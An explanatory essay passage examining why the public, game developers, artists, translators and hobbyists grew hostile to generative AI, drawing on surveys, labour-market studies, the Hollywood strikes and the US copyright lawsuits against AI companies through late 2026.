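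One explanation is that people judge their own use separately from the effect on everyone else. Someone can find a chatbot handy for letters and still expect AI to flood the internet with fraud. Thirty per cent of adults, or about six in ten users, said that chatbots helped their productivity, and only 5 per cent of adults said that they hurt it. People were also less gloomy about AI's effect on their own lives than on society, with 23 per cent expecting a good effect on their lives and 31 per cent a bad one.

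People also distinguish between uses of AI. Annenberg asked about 13 areas of life, some in the spring of 2026 and some in the summer. Medical research was the only one where more people expected good (57 per cent) than harm (16 per cent). Privacy had the worst result, with 6 per cent expecting good and 69 per cent harm. For the creative arts, the main subject of the disputes at DeviantArt and on Reddit, 22 per cent expected good and 43 per cent harm. The public was therefore less worried about art than about privacy, children's safety online or jobs.

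Some people also have little choice about using AI. Search engines put AI summaries at the top of their results, and 60 per cent of adults read them. Among employed adults, 38 per cent use chatbots for work, and some of them must feel, like the painter in China, that they had no choice once their colleagues had started. The survey did not ask whether people wanted to use AI, so these figures don't show how many use it reluctantly.

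Non-users alone don't explain the mismatch, since even heavy users are no more likely to expect good than harm. But when NORC asked about AI's effect on society over the next 20 years without offering an "equal" answer, 66 per cent of daily users expected AI to improve it, compared with 19 per cent of people who never used it. NORC suggests that familiarity builds confidence. It probably does for some people, but liking AI may also lead people to use it, as with the programmers in Stack Overflow's survey.

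Suppose familiarity really does create approval. In Annenberg's survey, heavy users were 20 points more likely than non-users to expect a good effect. If the extra 16 per cent of adults who took up chatbots had all become as positive as heavy users, the national figure would have risen by

0.16 × 20 = 3.2 points

Even a rapid spread of the tools could win over only a few people in every hundred, and a slight loss of enthusiasm among everyone else would be enough to hide that gain. This makes the mismatch between the tools' spread and public opinion less surprising.

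People also hear much more about AI than they did a few years ago, which could have soured users and non-users alike.

About seven in ten non-users thought it unlikely that they would use a chatbot in the next year, and six in ten gave lack of interest as a major reason for not using one. Gottfried and colleagues asked them about only five possible reasons: lack of interest, privacy, accuracy, not knowing how, and fear of being judged. The list did not include the use of artists' work without permission, so the survey can't show how many people avoid chatbots on principle.

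### Data centres

Opposition to data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, grew much faster than opposition to AI in 2026. Between spring and summer, the share of Annenberg's respondents who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49 to 61 per cent. Among the 1,241 people who answered both times, opposition rose by about 12.5 points, so the increase came from people changing their minds. Their expectations of AI's effect on the country did not measurably change.

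Liking AI seems to make little difference to whether people oppose data centres. Sixty per cent of heavy AI users opposed one nearby, as did 64 per cent of non-users. *American opposition to AI grows* (Alexander, 2026) describes a poll by the energy news site Heatmap with 75 per cent against, and one by Fox News with 70 per cent. Opponents in the Fox poll mostly gave energy and water as their reasons, and far fewer mentioned disliking AI.

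Candidates in the November midterm elections responded to public opposition to data centers. In Michigan, the Republican running for the Senate backed a one-year halt to construction. In Pennsylvania, the Democratic governor called his Republican challenger the "number one fan of data centers", and she ran an advertisement blaming him for "data centers in our backyards".

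## How much of the hostility comes from fear of losing work?

Concept artists could use Artbreeder's odd pictures without fearing for their commissions, but the image generators of 2022 gave them reason to worry about losing work. On this explanation, people who had enjoyed the earlier tools opposed the newer ones because they saw them as competition.

The timing of the hostility is consistent with fear of losing work. Several art sites banned AI pictures in the autumn of 2022, within months of the first capable image generators going on sale. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike, partly over AI, five months after ChatGPT appeared. AI Dungeon's players, by contrast, were customers, and a better model didn't compete with them for work.

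If fear of losing work is the main cause of the hostility, people whose work the tools can do should be the most hostile, and people with no income at stake should be fairly relaxed.

### The Hollywood strikes of 2023

The Writers Guild of America, the union for American film and television writers, went on strike on 2 May 2023, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA followed on 14 July. Both wanted better pay from streaming services, but AI became one of the best-known issues. The writers had asked for limits on its use, and the studios offered annual meetings about new technology instead.

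The contract that ended the writers' strike in September let writers use AI if the studio agreed, but studios could not force them to. Studios also could not use AI-written text to reduce a writer's credit or pay, and they had to tell writers when material they gave them was AI-written. In November the actors won rules on consent and payment for digital copies of their faces and voices.

The union contract's terms suit people who were worried about their income and wanted to decide for themselves how to use the tools. Someone who rejected generative AI on principle would hardly have settled for them. But unions bargain over pay and working conditions, so the contract is weak evidence of what else the members disliked.

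### Game developers soured quickly

The best evidence for the job-loss explanation comes from the Game Developers Conference (GDC), a trade event that annually surveys people who make video games. The table combines its *State of the Game Industry* reports from 2024, 2025 and 2026.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the industry: negative | 18% | 30% | 52% |
| Mixed | 57% | 51% | 30% |
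| Positive | 21% | 13% | 7% |
| Respondents who use generative AI at work | 31% | 36% | 36% |
| Wording of the question | "will have" | "is having" | "is having" |

The American public's concern about AI barely changed after 2023, but game workers' opinions of it kept getting worse even as they continued to use the tools, which suggests a cause closer to their own industry.

The surveys are not strictly comparable. In 2024 GDC asked people to predict the effect of AI, and in later years it asked about the effect so far, which may explain some of the first rise. In 2026 GDC also widened the sample to include more investors, marketers and support staff, and it warned that reliable comparisons with earlier years would not be possible until 2027.

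The wider sample probably made the 2026 result look milder. Visual and technical artists were the most negative (64 per cent), followed by designers and writers (63) and programmers (59). These three groups made up 16, 22 and 17 per cent of the sample, so together they averaged about 62 per cent. For the whole sample to reach 52, everyone else must have averaged about

(52 − 0.55 × 62) ÷ 0.45 = 40 per cent

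If the three groups' share of the sample had fallen from 65 to 55 per cent when GDC widened it, the change would have lowered the total by a tenth of the 22-point gap, or about two points. The real shares are unknown, but an effect of that size would be small next to a rise of 22 points.

Executives and people in business operations were the most favourable, with 19 per cent of each group positive. Managers were also more likely to use the tools than the people they managed, at 47 per cent compared with 29 per cent.

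### Layoffs, and the programmers' change of mind

Game workers had other reasons to be anxious. Of the 2026 respondents, 28 per cent had been laid off in the previous two years, and 17 per cent in the last year. Layoffs in that last year were most common among designers and writers (20 per cent) and least common among people in business operations (8 per cent), so the groups' opinions of AI roughly follow their job security.

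Companies rarely blamed AI for the cuts, though. When GDC asked people affected by layoffs what reasons their employer had given, 43 per cent named restructuring and about 6 per cent named automation or AI. Employers might prefer not to admit to replacing staff with software, but the end of the pandemic boom is a good alternative explanation. An analyst at Omdia, the research firm that works on the survey with GDC, estimated that the pandemic brought the industry about $50 billion in extra revenue in 2020 and 2021, and said that companies then cut staff as spending returned to normal.

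So AI probably didn't cause most of these layoffs, but it arrived while many people were already looking for work. People fear a new competitor more when their trade is shrinking.

The programmers' answers are some of the strongest evidence for the job-loss explanation. In the 2024 survey they were among the groups most likely to expect a positive effect, while artists and writers leaned negative. Two years later, 59 per cent of programmers were negative, and the gap between them and the artists was small enough to be chance. In those two years, coding tools went from suggesting lines of code to writing whole programs. Artists had faced competing tools earlier and had also turned negative earlier.

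But programmers outside games had the same coding tools, and in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey 62 per cent of programmers had a favourable view of using AI. Part of the difference comes from the questions asked, since a programmer can find a tool useful and still think it bad for the industry. The rest may come from game programmers working beside artists and writers who dislike AI, in companies that keep cutting staff.

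### What has happened to work and pay

Freelancers on online marketplaces have the clearest losses. *Winners and losers of generative AI* (2025) reports that, after ChatGPT's launch, demand for skills it could replace, such as writing and translation, fell 20 to 50 per cent below the earlier trend. The sharpest fall was in jobs lasting one to three weeks. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, a 2025 paper that reviews this research, cites a 17 per cent drop in postings for image creation and a finding that image generators reduced the employment and earnings of freelance artists, including highly rated ones.

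*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026), by the director of applied sciences at the payments company Ramp, uses data on what Ramp's business customers buy. It reports that freelance marketplaces' share of these firms' spending fell from 0.66 per cent at the end of 2021 to 0.14 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. More than half of the firms that had used such marketplaces in the spring of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later. The firms that had relied on them most added only about three cents of AI spending for every dollar they cut from marketplaces. Some firms may have hired the same freelancers directly, which these figures would miss.

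Surveys of artists vary a lot, largely because of who answers.

| Survey | Who answered | Reported effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Freelance League of Japan, reported January 2026 | Manga artists, illustrators and other creative workers | About 12% lost income in the past year |
| Nikkei and the Freelance Association, spring 2026 | About 300 Japanese creators | 22% lost income in the past year |
| Association of Photographers (UK), reported February 2026 | 600 of about 3,000 members | 58% lost work |
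| Jiang and colleagues, October 2025 to January 2026 | 378 professional visual artists, mostly North American and European | 54% say their income fell |

The first two results come from The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* and Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact*. The photographers' figure comes from Schonauer (2026), *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI, Says Survey*. If none of the photographers who ignored the questionnaire had lost work, the share for the whole association would be 0.58 × 600 ÷ 3,000, or about 12 per cent. The true share is probably between 12 and 58 per cent.

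Jiang, Taylor and Agnew ran the fourth survey for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026). They checked that respondents were professional artists, but recruited them through the first author's contacts, a convention and social media, and described the survey as a study of AI's effect on the workplace. As they acknowledge, this probably attracted people with strong and negative views.

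Official pay data show less disruption. In the Association for Cultural Economics International's *Creative work in the age of generative AI*, the economist Christos Makridis compares American artistic occupations that are more and less exposed to language models. In the early period, earnings in the more exposed occupations did not fall sharply relative to the others, and the results for employment were unclear. Hours changed more than pay. His measure of exposure is based on text models, so it may miss much of what image generators did to illustrators.

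Translators faced automation long before ChatGPT. *Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) found that translator employment fell in the parts of the United States where people used Google Translate more. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British union, 36 per cent of the translators who responded said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 43 per cent said it had reduced their income (*4 in 10 translators are losing work to AI*, The Next Web, 2024).

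Among employees, the worst signs are for the young. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, used American payroll records. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the less exposed ones. Since

0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81

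the exposed group ended up 19 per cent below where it would have been if it had kept pace. Older workers had no comparable gap. The researchers call these figures descriptive, because the gap shrinks when they account for education and part of it began before AI tools were common.

Danish records give some reason to doubt that AI is responsible for lost work. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to their pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, people who used chatbots had fared no differently from similar people who didn't, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects above 2 per cent. Young people's employment did fall in exposed occupations, but the firms that had adopted chatbots didn't cause the fall. The 11 occupations include journalists and software developers but not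 illustrators or translators, and the data end in December 2024.

American studies that find no effect are harder to interpret. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) starts from surveys in which workers reported that AI saved them between 1.4 and 2.2 per cent of their hours. Even if employers had turned every saved hour into a job cut, employment would have fallen by about 2 per cent. Meng and Chen re-estimated two comparisons of the kind these studies make and found that neither was precise enough to rule out a loss of that size.

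Most of any lost work came after the anger began. Spending on freelance marketplaces among Ramp's customers started to shrink only around the third quarter of 2024, and the early gap among young American workers was smaller than today's. The artists who campaigned in the autumn of 2022 must have been responding mainly to losses they expected, or to something other than money.

### When the competitor is better at one kind of drawing

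*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) examines illustrators and comic artists on the Japanese site Pixiv who did not take up AI as a main tool. After a popular image generator launched, the illustrators posted significantly less and their pictures received fewer bookmarks. The changes were smaller for comic artists, whose characters must look the same in every panel, something the generator did badly.

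Both groups used the same site, read the same news and had similar reasons to object to AI training on their work. They differed mainly in how well AI could do their job. Kim and colleagues also found that illustrators who drew characters popular with AI users, such as Pokémon, reduced their posting the most. So competition affects how much artists post, though posting less is not the same as hostility.

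Competition can't easily explain why digital artists on DeviantArt posted less after the site launched its own generator, because Lin found no sign that AI pictures drew viewers away from human artists there.

### Exposed workers who use the tools anyway

In late 2025, Bowker and Rodrigues (2026) surveyed members of Quebec's professional association of translators for *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*. Members commonly reported losing work, but of the 307 who gave their overall feeling about AI in the profession, just over a fifth were negative, 44 per cent had mixed feelings and over a quarter were positive. If exposure is what matters, these translators should be among the most hostile groups, because AI is particularly good at translating between English and French.

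Translators have had longer to get used to AI. A representative of the American Translators Association told Michigan Public (2024) that its members had been working AI into their routines since about 2016, when machine translation improved sharply. Some of those who hated the change have probably left since then, which would make the remaining group look more content. The Quebec question covered older translation software as well as generative AI. Mixed feelings did not mean that respondents felt safe, since 29 per cent of the 197 people who answered a later question were thinking of leaving the profession because of AI.

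*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) describes interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers. Of the 16 who said generative AI was replacing human work, 13 used it (81 per cent), compared with 8 of the other 14 (57 per cent). The sample is far too small to prove that the threat drives people to use AI, but it didn't keep most of them away. Mostafizur Rahman, a graphic designer who uses AI, said that a logo that used to take three to five days now takes 15 minutes at most, "and due to that, many are losing their jobs."

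A freelancer whose competitors use AI can't refuse it without losing work to them, so using it is weak evidence of approval. A senior game artist in Ukraine told GDC, "AI is theft. I have to use it, otherwise I'm gonna get fired."

Other creative workers are more relaxed. In Adobe's *How creatives are thinking about AI* (2026), the largest group, 41 per cent, was open to AI but not fully convinced, and 86 per cent of that group said it had been positive for their work. Adobe sells AI tools to these people, so it had a strong incentive to look for a group that was content with AI. Creative Boom's *The state of the creative industry 2026* (2026), a survey of 882 people by a magazine for designers, described a profession whose members use tools they don't trust.

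### Angry people with no job at stake

Fear of losing work doesn't explain hobbyists' hostility well. The hobbyists among the Chinese painters stayed warier of AI than the professionals did, and the *Twin Peaks* fans who fought their moderators over AI art were protecting a forum. Some hobbyists do sell pictures or hope to turn professional, but that can't be true of everyone who dislikes AI pictures of a television character. Of the 50 or so students GDC surveyed, 74 per cent worried about their job prospects and 57 per cent thought AI was bad for the industry.

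Even among professionals, dislike of generative AI extends well beyond those who report losing income to it. In Jiang and colleagues' survey, 99 per cent disliked generative AI and 54 per cent said it had cut their income, so at least 45 per cent disliked it without reporting a loss of income. Since 80 per cent felt that they were competing with AI, at least 19 per cent disliked it without feeling that they were. One respondent had tried Midjourney while it was still in testing and stopped on learning that its makers had used artists' work without permission.

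GDC made a similar comparison in 2025 and found that developers who had lost their jobs in the past year were no more likely to have concerns about generative AI than those who hadn't. This counts against the idea that the hostility is a reaction to hardship, but it is a weak test of fear. Most of the layoffs had little to do with AI, people who still have a job can be afraid of losing it, and so many developers already had concerns (84 per cent in 2024) that there was little room for the share to be higher among those who had lost their jobs.

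GDC also asked respondents about their specific worries in 2025, and it listed intellectual property theft, energy use and the quality of AI output ahead of job losses, which "several" people mentioned. People may prefer to cite a principle even when money is part of their reason. But if their own jobs had been the only concern, fewer of them would probably have mentioned energy use.

### Duolingo and other people's jobs

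Duolingo, the language-learning app, had been selling lessons with an AI tutor since 2023 without much protest. In June 2024 Michigan Public reported that the feared mass loss of translators' jobs had not happened, "including even at Duolingo". In April 2025 Duolingo's chief executive, Luis von Ahn, told staff that the company would become "AI-first". It would gradually stop paying contractors for work that AI could do, and teams would get new staff only if they couldn't automate more of their work.

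Users flooded Duolingo's social media accounts with complaints. Some posted that they were deleting the app and giving up years-long streaks of daily practice. Luis von Ahn, the chief executive, later said that he had not given enough context and that he did not see AI as replacing the company's employees.

Most of these people were learning Spanish or Japanese for fun or for travel, and the announcement didn't threaten their income. They had accepted AI in the lessons, but now the company had openly connected AI to other people losing work, so solidarity explains the reaction better than self-interest does. Some also feared the lessons would get worse. The anger had little visible effect on user numbers. The app had 40 per cent more daily users between April and June than a year earlier, although growth had been faster in the previous quarter.

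Artists also feel this concern for each other. One illustrator told Jiang and colleagues that it was demoralising to see younger artists "giving up because they don't see a future in art".

### Losing standing without losing pay

People can keep their jobs and still lose much of what made the work worthwhile. A comic artist in the same survey was discouraged less by AI pictures than by people who didn't seem to care that the pictures looked bad. Others had begun recording themselves at work to prove that their pictures were their own. These complaints are not about income, so a guaranteed salary would not resolve them.

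Employers can cause a similar loss by changing what the work involves. Most of the Quebec translators who had an opinion agreed that they now spent more of their time correcting machine output and less translating from scratch. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) argues that freelancers who depend on AI to survive have less time to learn in depth, while clients pay less for freelancers' existing skills, and that each problem makes the other worse.

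Loss of standing also helps explain the hostility of hobbyists. A painter who has spent ten years learning to draw, and never earned anything from it, still loses standing if other people stop being impressed. The owner of a small Norwegian studio told GDC that the studio had no use for tools that create game assets, "because creating the game is what gives us joy."

These motives overlap, and none of the surveys had people weigh them against each other. An illustrator might be afraid they won't be able to pay next year's rent, angry on behalf of a friend who lost a contract, and hurt that a client couldn't tell their work from a generated image, but a survey would record all of this as a single "strongly dislike".

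### The reply that the tools create work

Defenders of AI point out that the same tools have created jobs. *Winners and losers of generative AI* found that demand for freelance machine learning programmers grew by 24 per cent and that demand for people to build AI chatbots nearly tripled. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) found that clients on the freelance marketplace Upwork offer about 52 per cent more for AI-related projects than for other projects of the same kind, and that postings for video and animation had grown by about a third relative to the rest of the marketplace. Chin and colleagues work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both profit from demand for AI-related work.

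In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that about 8 per cent of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks because of the tools, and about 17 per cent had where the employer actively supported their use. Some users had moved to better-paid occupations, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but too few had moved to raise average earnings.

All of this is compatible with widespread hostility, because the gains often go to people other than those who lose work. On Upwork, postings for content writing fell more than twice as fast as postings overall between early 2023 and early 2025, and a writer who loses that work usually can't switch quickly to building chatbots. *Winners and losers of generative AI* also found that demand for beginners generally fell, even in the kinds of work that AI was helping to expand. Kim and colleagues' illustrators seem to have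 hedged rather than changed careers, drawing a wider range of characters and avoiding the tags that AI users favoured.

Wider access is a stronger point in the defenders' favour. Small businesses that could never pay a designer were already making their own graphics with DALL·E mini in 2022, so no designer lost a fee. A solo game developer in Germany told GDC that AI was fair for anything too large for one person and a few freelancers, since it is "worse to NOT make the game". But clients who used to pay designers can also use the same software.

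Some developers feel they need AI but still object to some uses of it. One in Washington State, who was paying for a game out of savings, told GDC that it was impossible to compete without using AI to some extent, but refused to put anything AI-generated into the game.

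## What ethical objections did critics raise, and how do defenders answer them?

Much of the hostility, including that of hobbyists, can't be explained by fear of losing income. Many critics say that companies took artists' work without asking and that the tools waste energy. They also object to software that imitates living artists, and many don't consider its output art.

### How artists found their own pictures

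Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on parts of LAION-5B, a dataset that the German non-profit LAION published in the spring of 2022. It lists web addresses and captions for almost six billion images but doesn't contain the images themselves. LAION went through a public archive of the web, selected images that came with a written description, and used CLIP to discard those whose description didn't fit. It did not ask the people who had posted the images.

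Anyone could download the list, but few artists could search its billions of entries. In September 2022 a small company called Spawning opened a website, Have I Been Trained?, where visitors could type a name or upload a picture to see the closest matches. Some artists found years of their own work. An artist known online as Lapine uploaded a photograph of her face and found pictures that a doctor had taken for her medical file.

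Finding a picture in the list did not prove that Stable Diffusion's developers had trained on it, because they used only parts of the list. Artists couldn't check DALL·E 2 or Midjourney, because the companies had not published their data. Critics therefore had the most evidence about Stable Diffusion, the most open of the three projects.

### Consent, credit and payment

Critics often sum up their demands as consent, credit and compensation, meaning that a company should ask people before training on their work, name them and pay them.

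Consent and credit are both harder to get right than they sound. The creative workers interviewed for *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) wanted to know how long a company would keep their work, and whether it would do so after they had left. Almost all of them thought that AI could not yet replace them, but many worried that it would improve, so they might regret a one-time permission. Meng and colleagues, reviewing earlier interviews, report that some artists don't want credit if it means attaching their names to bad AI pictures.

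Not all artists want to be paid. Lovato, Zimmerman and colleagues surveyed 459 artists between March and September 2023 for *Foregrounding Artist Opinions* (2024). Eighty per cent wanted companies to disclose their training data in detail, but 51 per cent said they did not need payment. Asked about fair terms, the largest group, 23 per cent, said they didn't need to profit but didn't want for-profit companies to profit either. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) breaks down the answers of 252 artists, probably the first group that Lovato and colleagues recruited.

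| What the artist would consider fair | Share |
|---|---|
| A share of revenue (three versions) | 25% |
| No payment, but no for-profit use | 22% |
| Would donate the work freely | 20% |
| None of the options | 10% |
| A flat fee | 9% |
| Other answers | 14% |

About a third of these artists might have accepted a royalty or a fee. A licensing deal would not have satisfied the 22 per cent who objected to commercial use, though they might not have objected to a free notebook from a university. Lovato and colleagues recruited some of the artists through flyers, social media and personal contacts and the rest through a commercial survey panel, so the percentages can't be generalised to all artists. Opinion among those surveyed was mixed. Forty-five per cent called AI art models a positive development, 62 per cent called them a threat to art workers, and 22 per cent agreed with both statements.

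### Learning or copying?

Defenders usually reply, like the pinned post on r/DefendingAIArt, that a model learns from pictures much as a person does. The size of the file partly supports them. The first public version of Stable Diffusion took up about four gigabytes, and its developers had trained it on about 2.3 billion pictures, so the space available for each one was

4,000,000,000 ÷ 2,300,000,000 = 1.7 bytes

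That is less than two letters of text, so the file can't hold copies of all the pictures, although the model did memorise some. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and other computer scientists extracted about a hundred near-copies from Stable Diffusion, mostly by typing in the captions of pictures that had appeared many times in the training data.

Two federal judges in San Francisco disagreed in June 2025 about whether training a model is comparable to human learning. William Alsup, hearing a case book authors had brought against Anthropic, thought that complaining about competition from a trained model was like complaining that schools teach children to write well. Two days later, in a similar case against Meta, Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison because a schoolchild cannot help one person produce countless competing books in almost no time.

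Alsup's comparison seems to describe training fairly, and Chhabria's reply seems fair about the consequences, but neither settles whether a company should ask permission first. Programmers had already complained that Copilot did not follow the terms on which they shared their code. Tech Policy Press' *A New Contract for Artists in the Age of Generative AI* makes a similar point about pictures shared on condition of credit, since image generators do not name the people whose work they were trained on.

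### Imitating living artists

Greg Rutkowski, a Polish painter of dragons and battles for fantasy games, became the best-known case. After Stable Diffusion came out, users found that adding his name to a prompt made almost any scene more dramatic. *Generative AI and Artists* (Wang, Bell and colleagues, 2023) examined about 1.5 million different Stable Diffusion prompts. Nearly 46 per cent named an artist, and Rutkowski was among the most popular choices.

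Rutkowski had put English captions on his pictures online. Captions like these help blind people and search engines, but they also helped the model connect his name with his style. He complained that his name was turning up beside pictures he hadn't painted, and he feared that people would soon be unable to find his real work.

In version 2 of Stable Diffusion, released in November 2022, putting Rutkowski's name in a prompt had much less effect. Stability AI had replaced the part of the model that interprets prompts, and said it had not removed particular artists from the training data. Many users complained that the company had crippled the program, and one of them later trained an add-on that restored Rutkowski's style.

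The defenders' reply on style is legally strong. Copyright protects particular works, so anyone may paint dragons in Rutkowski's manner, and every illustrator has learned partly by imitating others. But a human imitator needs years of practice and signs the result with a different name, whereas an image generator produces the imitation from the artist's own name, which has commercial value. Wang and colleagues asked 168 people to choose between pieces of wall art at various prices, and on average they valued a picture in a named artist's style at $4.67 more. The value varied widely, and some people would have paid less for such a picture.

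The photo app Lensa brought the argument to people who had never used an image generator. In late November 2022 it began selling "magic avatars", sets of portraits made with Stable Diffusion from 10 to 20 selfies that customers uploaded. A set cost a few dollars, and the app soon topped Apple's download chart. Artists noticed scrawls like signatures in the corners of some portraits and took them as proof of theft. Defenders answered that the model had learned that paintings often have a scrawl in the corner, and Prisma Labs, the app's maker, said that the portraits were not replicas of any particular artwork. The defenders were probably right about the scrawls, but artists still saw them as further evidence that the model had been trained on their work.

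During the Studio Ghibli craze of March 2025, OpenAI said it refused to imitate individual living artists but allowed the styles of whole studios. Critics found this distinction unconvincing because Hayao Miyazaki, the studio's co-founder, was alive and had shaped its style more than anyone. They also shared a clip from a 2016 documentary in which he calls a computer animation "an insult to life itself". He was reacting to an animated creature that dragged itself along by its head and reminded him of a disabled friend, not to software that redraws photographs.

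Most people who joined the Ghibli craze plainly loved the films, and few would otherwise have paid an illustrator, so the craze was weak evidence that AI takes work from artists. It better supported the complaint that artists lose control over what their style is used for, especially after the White House posted a Ghibli-style picture of a weeping woman under arrest.

### Art without effort

Some critics would object even if every artist had agreed to the training and received a royalty. They think that art matters because a person struggled to make it or meant something by it, and that writing a prompt involves too little of either.

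Many people seem to share some version of this view. In four experiments reported in *Defending humankind*, with 1,708 participants in all, people liked the same artwork less, thought it less creative and felt less awe when it was labelled as made by AI. In a survey described in Béchard and Kreiman's *People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist*, 62 per cent of respondents said they would like a favourite work less if they learned that no human had made it, and 32 per cent said it would make no difference.

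The experiments show that people care about a picture's origin, but they can't show whether people should. A defender can call this prejudice, because the picture is identical and only the label has changed. But people also care whether a letter came from a friend or a painting is a forgery, and few would call that foolish, so an identical picture isn't enough to prove prejudice.

Defenders have a better reply when they point to how some people use the tools. The early CLIP users who painted over half-finished images clearly put in effort and intention. The objection is much stronger against someone who types one line and posts the first result. *Deconstructing arguments against AI art*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, suggests that the anger partly reflects people's worries about their own value and purpose as AI improves. This could be true of some critics, but it doesn't answer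 their argument.

### Art for people who can't draw

AIhub's *Understanding artists' perspectives on generative AI art and transparency, ownership, and fairness* (2025) discusses both the complaint about exploitation and the hope that AI will make artistic expression accessible to more people. A person with no training can illustrate a story for a child, and someone with limited use of their hands can still make a picture. Lovato and colleagues describe a project in which the artist Cosmo Wenman used Midjourney with three blind researchers, Brandon Biggs, Lindsay Yazzolino and Joshua Miele. The team talked about using technology to "enhance agency".

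Accessibility is a good argument for having image generators, but a weaker one for training them without permission. A generator whose makers had licensed every picture would give a disabled person nearly the same access. Wang and colleagues suggest that restricting the training data would limit what such a model could produce, and licences would add to its cost, so the people who gain most from free tools would probably lose something. Neither side has much evidence about how much they would lose.

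### Energy and water

Critics say that AI wastes electricity and cooling water on things nobody needed. In 2022 the amounts were small. Researchers who tested image generators the following year measured an average of about 3 watt-hours per picture. At that rate, the four million pictures a day that DALL·E 2 was making in November 2022 used

4,000,000 × 3 = 12,000,000 watt-hours

or about as much electricity as 400 American homes use in a day.

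The image-generating notebooks that people loved in 2021 probably used more electricity per picture than Stable Diffusion. A graphics card that draws 250 watts for ten minutes to make one image uses about 42 watt-hours. Few people complained about that, so energy use can hardly have turned artists against Stable Diffusion.

Defenders often stress how little energy and water a single request uses. Google estimated in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours and about five drops of water. Thirty such prompts a day for a year would use 2.6 kilowatt-hours, about as much as an electric oven uses in an hour. The estimate excludes the energy used for training and the water used by power stations. Longer jobs, such as generating video or running an AI agent for hours, use far more than a text prompt.

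Critics have a stronger argument about AI's total use of resources. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, for AI and all other purposes, and expected their use to more than double by 2030. Even a small share of national use can strain one town's grid or water supply, so it makes sense that even heavy AI users oppose data centres near their homes, as the 2026 polls found. But this opposition grew years after artists and writers had turned hostile to AI.

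### What the courts have decided

American law lets people use copyrighted work without permission if the use is "fair". Judges consider the purpose of the use, the kind of work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for it. A use that does something new with the work, which lawyers call transformative, is more likely to be fair. Most of the lawsuits depend on whether training is transformative and whether the trained model takes customers from the people whose work it was trained on.

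*Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) counted 138 lawsuits by 29 August 2026. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) added eight more for November.

Contreras (2026), a University of Utah law professor, summarises the early rulings. Judge Alsup held that Anthropic's training was fair use but that building a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic then settled with the authors for about $1.5 billion, according to The Final Column's *AI Copyright Litigation Tracker* (2025). Judge Chhabria thought that training would usually not be fair use, but he ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs' lawyers had argued their case badly.

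The first appeals court to consider the question ruled against Ross Intelligence on 29 September 2026, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Ross, a start-up that no longer exists, had used material from Westlaw, a legal research service, to build a rival search tool. The court pointed out that this was not a generative AI case, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports. Ross's aim of competing directly with Westlaw had strongly influenced the lower court, according to Dunning and Bepko (2026), in *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation*. Illustrators could try to use the same reasoning against image generators. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called the decision a disservice to fair use.

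The largest case combines about a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those of the Authors Guild and *The New York Times*. In September the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*).

| Dispute | Material | Position in late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross | Legal summaries | Not fair use, upheld on appeal | Law360 |
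| Authors v. Anthropic | Books | Training fair, pirated library not; settled | Contreras |
| Authors v. Meta | Books | Meta won on fair use; trial due on other issues | Contreras |
| News publishers and authors v. OpenAI and Microsoft | News and books | Awaiting a ruling | Hendrix |
| Andersen and other artists v. Stability AI | Pictures | Pending in August | ChatGPT Is Eating the World |
| Disney v. Midjourney | Film and cartoon characters | Pending in August | ChatGPT Is Eating the World |
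| Record companies v. Suno and Udio | Recordings | One of three companies had settled with Suno, two of three with Udio | ChatGPT Is Eating the World |
| Programmers v. GitHub | Code | On appeal in August | ChatGPT Is Eating the World |

Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, which show how the dispute has divided former allies. The actors' and screenwriters' unions and the writers' group PEN America support the publishers. The American Library Association, Authors Alliance and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, support OpenAI and Microsoft. Libraries and digital rights groups have relied on fair use for decades and have reason to fear a ruling that narrows it. The foundation behind Wikipedia, whose volunteers wrote much of what language models learned from, supports neither side. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026)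 reports that OpenAI has cited arguments from the American government, among others.

The legal case against the companies has also changed since 2022. Copyright Alliance (2026), a brief from a group that represents rights holders, argues that companies now buy and sell licences for training data, so a developer that copies for free deprives the owner of a sale. Early critics could not have made this argument with much confidence, because the market hardly existed. On the other side, Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends for 2026 Copyright Litigation* (2026) reported that judges were beginning to agree that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, though this was before the Ross appeal.

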